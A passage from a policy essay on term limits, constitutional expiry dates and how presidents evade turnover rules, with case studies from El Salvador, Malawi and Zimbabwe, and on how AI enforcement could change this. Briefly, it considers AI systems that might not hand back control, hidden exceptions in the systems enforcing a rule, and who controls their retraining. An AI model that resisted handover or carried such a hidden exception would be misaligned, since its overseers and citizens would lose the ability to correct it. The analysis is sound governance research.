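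The Michigan campaign shows why. House (2026) reports in *Michigan elections* that labour, business and campaign groups spent nearly $3 million opposing a convention. They warned that special interests could use it to undo recent gains, including an amendment protecting abortion that voters passed in 2022. Even groups that disagree about almost everything can each have a clause they want to protect, and a convention puts every clause at risk. Michigan won't ask voters again until 2042, according to the Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *A Brief Michigan Constitutional History*.

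Legislatures have sometimes ignored the result of a vote on whether to call a constitutional convention, or failed to hold the vote when required. More people voted yes than no in Hawaii in 1996 and in Maryland in 2010, but both legislatures said the law required a majority of everyone who voted in the election, including those who skipped the question. Oklahoma's constitution requires a vote every 20 years, but officials have not held one since 1970, according to Ballotpedia's *Convention-referred constitutional amendment*.

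These states can still change. Michigan voters could reject a convention partly because they can amend single clauses, as they did on abortion. But a scheduled vote on calling a convention changes little when "no" is the safe answer, and people who have lived under one constitution for centuries might be even more cautious about replacing it.

### How long constitutions last now

Governments replace or suspend most national constitutions even without an expiry date. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, counted 792 constitutional systems between 1789 and 2006. Governments had replaced 518 of them and suspended 82, which left 192 in force. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton report that only half last more than nineteen years, which happens to be very close to the figure Jefferson calculated.

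University of Illinois' *Well Constituted Constitutions* (2007) gives the average lifespan of a constitution as 32 years in western Europe, 19 in Asia, 12.4 in Latin America and about 10 in Africa.

A new constitution often changes less than it seems to. The Dominican Republic has had 29 since 1844, and Elkins and colleagues describe its government as authoritarian throughout the period when it wrote them. Chile, by contrast, became a democracy under the constitution that Pinochet's dictatorship had written, after amending it heavily. Only about half of all new constitutions came into force within three years of a change of regime. Replacing the text is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for replacing the people in power.

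Elkins and colleagues think the main threat to a constitution is an ambitious president or prime minister who finds its limits inconvenient. Such a leader can respect the limits, amend them or throw the document out. Throwing it out is less attractive if courts and rivals would resist, and less necessary if amendment is easy. Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions with flexible amendment rules lasted longer. Ginsburg and Melton argue, for example, that Norway's has survived since 1814 largely because it is easy to change, in a paper described by The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014). By their count, only 14 of about 900 national constitutions have reached a hundred years.

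Constitutions usually end when a leader throws them out. No leader could do that if soldiers and officials were AI systems that could not disobey the constitution. Amendment would then be almost the only way to change the rules. An amendment procedure that is only awkward today, because people can get round it in a crisis, could permanently block change.

### Expiry dates for rules that AI enforces

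MacAskill proposes a modern version of Jefferson's rule in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), the last essay in his series "Better Futures". Because AGI could make a commitment binding forever, he wants every major new law or institution to include an end date, for example after 20 years, unless people reauthorise it. He describes all the essay's proposals as preliminary and expects many to prove mistaken.

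His precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Countries other than the United States were more willing to join because the first terms were temporary. This is one encouraging case, but Intelsat didn't give anyone control of an army, and members who disliked the interim terms could refuse to sign the permanent ones.

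If AI made politics and invention ten times faster, a law set to last 20 years would span 200 years' worth of change at today's pace. MacAskill therefore suggests that a law might instead end after AI systems have done a certain amount of computation. But whoever owns the computers could then bring the date forward or put it off. Ending the law after 20 calendar years or that amount of computation, whichever comes first, would at least prevent them from extending it beyond 20 years.

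Someone must also decide who can renew the law. MacAskill points out that if digital minds could vote, they would soon have nearly all the votes. A ruler could make millions of loyal AI voters and have them renew his powers every 20 years. Requiring the consent of living humans would block that, but it would also exclude digital minds that may deserve a say. Even a human vote would be a weak test if the voters were the same people who had passed the law. A stricter rule could require a separate majority among those who had come of age since then. That would recover some of what Jefferson wanted, but it would give a small group a veto.

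Madison's fear of being left without a government applies especially here. Suppose AI systems run the courts and police for 60 years and the third renewal fails. If no human judges or officers remain, voters would have to either renew the arrangement or go without courts and police. Anyone who sets such an expiry date would therefore need to keep trained people ready, with the authority to take over. The plan also depends on the AI systems handing over control when told to, and nobody can yet demonstrate that they reliably would.

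Some decisions can't expire, because nobody can undo them. A company that sends machines to another star system can't easily call them back, and a person who has altered his brain so that he can never change his mind won't vote to reverse the alteration. Limiting what anyone may make permanent is more useful in these cases than setting an expiry date. MacAskill suggests requiring international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system or claims anything found there. Restrictions on taking resources inside the solar system could begin only when they mattered, for example once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. He thinks temporary rules would also suit the rights of AI systems and the control of any national or international AGI project, since nobody yet knows what the right permanent rules would be.

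### Which rule fits which position

The tools in the table still work if nobody ages, because none of them depends on a person's health or date of birth.

| Position or rule | Tool | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| President or prime minister | One or two fixed terms | The same party or a chosen successor may carry on |
| Legislator | Limited terms with a long rest period, or selection by lot | Permanent officials and AI advisers gain influence |
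| Judge of the highest court | A single 18-year term | One party can make several appointments in a row |
| Professor or head of a laboratory | A fixed term of about 30 years in the post | Good teams break up |
| Founder with extra votes | Expiry after 10 or 15 years unless other shareholders extend it | Investors may force out a founder with good long-term plans |
| Trustee who helps choose other trustees | A limit on total years served | Trustees may pick successors who think alike |
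| Owner of a very large fortune | Regular taxes during life, in place of inheritance tax | Owners can move their wealth abroad |
| Emergency power or new institution | A sunset clause, with the earlier rules as the fallback | Renewal may become routine |
| Constitution | Easy amendment, plus a scheduled public vote | Voters nearly always choose no change |
| Rule that AI systems enforce | Expiry by date or computation, with renewal by living people | There may be nobody left who can take over |
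| Decision that nobody can undo | A ban until there is wide agreement | One country or company may break the ban |

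## Protecting turnover rules from the people they would remove

The people these rules would remove often have the power to change or block them. A president may control enough votes to amend the constitution, and a founder with most of the votes can block a limit on founders. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from presidential term limits.

### How presidents get round term limits

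Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, studied 234 presidential terms in 106 countries that were due to end between 2000 and August 2018. They found 60 attempts to get around the limit, about one for every four terms. By their count, a third of presidents who reached the end of their allotted time tried to stay, and outside the strongest democracies about half did. All who tried used methods that were at least arguably legal rather than simply ignoring the constitution.

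| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Get a court to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor and keep control of him | 6 | 2 |
| Adopt a new constitution and restart the count of terms | 5 | 5 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |

Sudan's 2005 constitution kept the old one's limit of two five-year terms. Omar al-Bashir, who had ruled since 1989, then counted his terms from zero and stayed until the army removed him in 2019. Vladimir Putin kept control of Russia while Dmitry Medvedev was president from 2008 to 2012, but most presidents who tried to rule through a successor found that the successor would not obey them. In Uganda, Yoweri Museveni's government abolished term limits in 2005 and, in 2017, the maximum age of 75 that would have barred him from the next election.

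In *Render unto Caesar Just a Little Bit Longer*, Maboudi, Nadi and Eisenstadt (2021) measured how much longer rulers stay in office by removing term limits. They fitted a Cox model to 1,044 national leaders, using data they assembled for 1875 to 2015. Leaders who removed a limit had a 42% lower risk of losing office. In the abstract, they describe this as staying over 40% longer, but if the yearly risk were constant, the average stay would be 72% longer (1 / 0.58 = 1.72).

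The true effect is probably smaller. The model gives each leader one label for his whole time in office, and a president who falls within a year has rarely had time to remove a limit, so the comparison group includes many leaders who would have lost power quickly anyway. Changing term limits also made no significant difference to the risk of removal in democracies. It was associated with less than half the usual risk in party-run regimes, but almost three times the usual risk in military regimes, where other officers may be expecting their turn.

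Evasion would do far more damage if rulers did not age. In Versteeg and colleagues' data, 40 of the 234 terms, or 17%, ended in a successful evasion. Suppose every ruler faced a ten-year limit and 17% of those who reached it got rid of it for good. Under the earlier assumptions, today's rulers would average 7.7 years in power instead of 6.8. Rulers with AI protection and no ageing would average 35 years instead of 9.7:

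9.7 + 0.94 × 0.17 × 160 ≈ 35 years

Here 0.94 is the chance of reaching the limit, and 160 is the number of further years a ruler who evaded it could expect.

### How El Salvador's limit fell and Malawi's held

El Salvador's 1983 constitution had six articles against consecutive presidential terms. Anyone who promoted re-election lost their rights as a citizen, no president could stay in office "even for one more day", and nobody could amend the rules requiring the presidency to change hands. *From Term Limits to No Limits* (Olmedo, 2025) describes how President Nayib Bukele's allies overcame these protections in just over four years.

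On 1 May 2021, El Salvador's Legislative Assembly dismissed every judge in the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. It appointed replacements the same day, without following the selection procedure in the constitution. Four months later the new judges ruled that President Nayib Bukele could run again, reasoning that the ban on immediate re-election applied only to the previous president. He won, and began a second term in June 2024.

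Bukele still could not run for a third term. Amending the constitution required votes by two successive legislatures, so in April 2024 the outgoing legislature voted to let a single legislature amend it, and the next one ratified the change in January 2025. Both legislatures kept the ban on amending the re-election rules. On 31 July 2025 the Assembly amended those rules anyway, by 57 votes to 3, in less than four hours. Presidents can now run as often as they like, for six-year terms. According to International IDEA's *Legislative Assembly approves indefinite presidential re-election* (2025), the Assembly also shortened Bukele's current term so that the new rules would apply from 2027.

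Two-thirds of Salvadorans said they had some or a lot of confidence in Bukele, but 58% thought people who criticised him or his government might suffer for it. Foreign governments did little. The US State Department had condemned the 2021 ruling as unconstitutional, but in 2025 neither the United States nor the European Union took an official position.

In Malawi, President Bakili Muluzi tried to abolish term limits in 2002. His party lacked the two-thirds majority it needed, so he bribed politicians and manipulated parliamentary rules to get rid of some opposition members. He also banned certain public gatherings, but a judge later struck down the ban. His party's youth militia intimidated opponents. When parliament voted that July, he fell three votes short. Eight members of his own party had campaigned against the change and voted against it.

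Muluzi then asked for just one extra term, which looked easier to win. But by then students, churches and foreign donors had joined the opposition, along with businessmen who hoped a new president would give them more government contracts. Opposition parties that had backed the first proposal refused to back the second. The bill went to a committee and never came out, and in early 2003 Muluzi announced that he would not run.

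### What has made limits hold, and what AI would weaken

In 12 of the 15 cases where presidents tried and failed to amend the constitution, popular resistance was the main reason. An amendment gives a divided opposition one visible event to organise against. Presidents in autocracies also tend to overestimate their support, because people hide what they think. In Burkina Faso in 2014, tens of thousands of people protested, some burned the parliament building, and the army forced Blaise Compaoré to resign after 27 years in power. But in Cameroon in 2008, Paul Biya used force against rioters, dozens of people died, and his amendment passed. Whether protest succeeds depends heavily on what soldiers do, so it would be much less effective against a president whose AI soldiers obeyed him.

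Presidents also failed in Zambia and Nigeria because their own parties turned against them. Other party leaders want their turn, which they can't have while the president stays. This check would keep working as long as human legislators had real votes. It would weaken if AI systems ran the ministries and election campaigns, because a president could then expel ambitious colleagues without losing anything he needed.

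Courts have a poor record of enforcing term limits. They helped the president in about 30% of the successful evasions, and only Colombia's constitutional court stopped an attempt. In 2010 it ruled out a referendum on a third term for Álvaro Uribe, who was extremely popular, and he stepped down. Niger's court also ruled against a referendum in 2009, but President Mamadou Tandja dissolved the court, appointed new judges and held the vote. These figures may understate the good courts do, because a president who expects to lose in court may never try. But a ruling has force only if officials carry it out. If AI systems replaced those officials, enforcement would depend on whether the systems were built to obey the court or the president.

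Foreign pressure also contributed in Niger. A West African bloc suspended the country, the United States and the European Union froze aid, and a coup removed Tandja in February 2010. Of the checks on leaders, AI would affect foreign pressure least directly, although a government that AI had made rich might not care about losing aid. El Salvador's experience suggests that foreign governments often have other priorities.

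A constitution can also prevent current officeholders from benefiting from a rule change. Zimbabwe is now testing such a clause, under which an amendment that lengthens the time a person may hold a public office cannot apply to anyone who has already held that office (Mbofana, 2026, *The Constitutional Court now needs to uphold and protect Zimbabwe’s supreme law*). In July 2026, President Emmerson Mnangagwa nevertheless signed an amendment that lengthens terms, including his own, from five years to seven and moves the next election from 2028 to 2030. The amendment also has Parliament, rather than voters, choose the president.

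The lower house had passed the bill by 216 votes to 42, according to Pindula News' *ConCourt reserves judgment in Kawa and Machingura challenge to CAB3* (2026). The justice minister had warned ruling-party legislators that they could lose their seats if they broke ranks, and had ruled out a secret ballot. The government held no referendum. Veritas, a legal monitoring group, argues in *Constitution Watch 8/2026* (2026) that the president could not validly sign the amendment without a referendum.

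The government replies that it followed the proper process, and supporters point out that the two-term limit remains. allAfrica's *Zimbabwe Court Challenges Renew Diaspora Scrutiny of the 2030 Amendment* (2026) reports that by the end of November the Constitutional Court had heard several challenges without ruling on them and had postponed others until January 2027. The court postponed one hearing to change the panel of judges, after objections to judges who owed their appointments to the disputed amendment, according to allAfrica's *Zimbabwe* (2026).

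Mnangagwa is 84, so his age still limits how long he can use any extension. Bukele is 45 and is likely to have longer. A treatment for ageing would remove that limit for both.

Dixon and Landau (2020) argue in *Constitutional End Games* that ambitious presidents are more likely to obey a term limit that makes them leave office for a while than one that bars them forever. Their absence also gives rivals time to grow stronger. An ageless president would lose little by waiting ten years, so a temporary bar might suit an ageless society. But he could keep returning to office for centuries, and he might control a stand-in during each break.

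### AI systems that stop obeying a leader

AI might also make limits easier to enforce. Suppose AI systems ran the army, the police and the treasury, and stopped accepting a president's orders at noon on the day his term ended. He would lose control of all three, and no soldier would have to risk his life by being the first to disobey. The systems could also require proof of a new election before each term, so a president who cancelled the election would lose his authority when his term ended.

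This would prevent an open seizure of power, but presidents have rarely needed one. An AI that enforced whatever the constitution and courts currently required would have stopped few, if any, of the 40 successful evasions. In El Salvador, it would have followed the 2021 ruling and continued to obey Bukele. To stop him, it would have had to decide that the judges held their seats unlawfully and overrule the country's highest court. An AI with the authority to do that would itself hold great power without a term limit.

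A narrower instruction, requiring less judgement, would have AI systems disregard any extension of the current holder's time in office, whoever approved it. Legislators could still change the rules for later presidents. Under this rule, Bukele's authority in El Salvador would have ended in 2024, and Mnangagwa's would end in 2028. The drawback is that a country could not keep a leader past the end of a term during a real emergency, such as an invasion on the eve of an election. A caretaker with limited powers might be enough then.

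A government that expects to stay in power has little reason to instruct AI systems to enforce turnover rules. Maboudi and colleagues cite research by Kristin McKie on African constitutions, which found that leaders accepted term limits when they were unsure of winning future elections, because the limits would also constrain their rivals. The best time to build such a rule into AI systems is therefore while power is contested and before the systems run the army.

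Whoever can retrain the AI systems that enforce a term limit can remove the limit without a vote. A country could require several institutions, including the opposition, to approve every update. But a president could try to replace the people who give that approval, as El Salvador's Assembly replaced its judges in a day. The approvers' appointments would need as much protection as the term limit. The approval requirement would also have to bind the company that built the systems.

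Verification may be the hardest part. As with AI-enforced treaties, the opposition would have to confirm that the systems in use were the ones it had inspected and contained no hidden exception. The systems would face their first real test on the day the president was due to leave, when a failure might be impossible to correct. Handing over real authority more often could partly address this, for example by giving command of the police to a different elected official for a week each year.

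If rules require renewed consent, an AI system could verify every ballot, but a correct count would not show that people voted freely or how many were afraid to vote no. Niger's 2009 referendum passed with a reported 90% of the vote while the opposition boycotted it. Rwanda's 2015 referendum, which allowed President Paul Kagame to run again, passed with at least 98.3%.

### Leaving a way to change the rule

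Declaring a term limit unchangeable does not guarantee that it will last. Honduras barred from public office anyone who advocated changing its limit, and in 2009 its army ousted a president suspected of wanting to stay in power. Less than six years later, the country's court abolished the limit. AI enforcement could make such a rule permanent in practice. That would be a mild form of lock-in, since new leaders would keep arriving with new aims, but the drafters might still have chosen a bad rule. Rigid rules can also protect the wrong arrangement. In Togo, a high threshold for amendments has blocked efforts to bring back term limits.

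One solution is an institution that nothing can change except the decisions of certain people, which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe in their paper for Forethought. They say liberal democracy may need some stability of this kind to survive in the long run. A ten-year term limit, for example, could be changed only by voters in two referendums held more than ten years apart, so that no president who obeyed the limit could be in office for both. Any change would apply only to people who had never been president.

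Any change to the procedure would have to go through the same procedure. El Salvador required two successive legislatures to approve an amendment, but Bukele's allies used that procedure to abolish the requirement. The drafters would also have to decide who can vote, including whether digital minds can, and that decision would become almost as hard to change as the limit.

### A checklist for a proposed rule

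| Question | What went wrong, or could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Does every extension exclude the current holder, including longer terms? | Zimbabwe's 2026 amendment lengthened the terms of people already in office |
| Is the amendment procedure as hard to change as the limit? | El Salvador's legislators loosened the procedure, then removed the limit |
| Are the judges safe from the person they may have to remove? | El Salvador's Assembly and Niger's president replaced theirs |
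| Do years already served still count under a new constitution? | Sudan's president started again from zero |
| Does the term end on time if there is no election? | All three presidents who delayed elections stayed on |
| Does the limit cover ruling through a stand-in? | Putin kept control while Medvedev was president |
| Can the holder's own party vote against him safely? | Zimbabwe's legislators faced losing their seats and had no secret ballot |
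| Does retraining the AI systems need approval from people the holder cannot replace? | A president could remove the rule without a vote |
| Can opponents inspect the AI systems actually in use? | A hidden exception might appear only on the day the term ends |
| Can people other than the holder still change the rule? | Togo's high threshold blocked the return of term limits |
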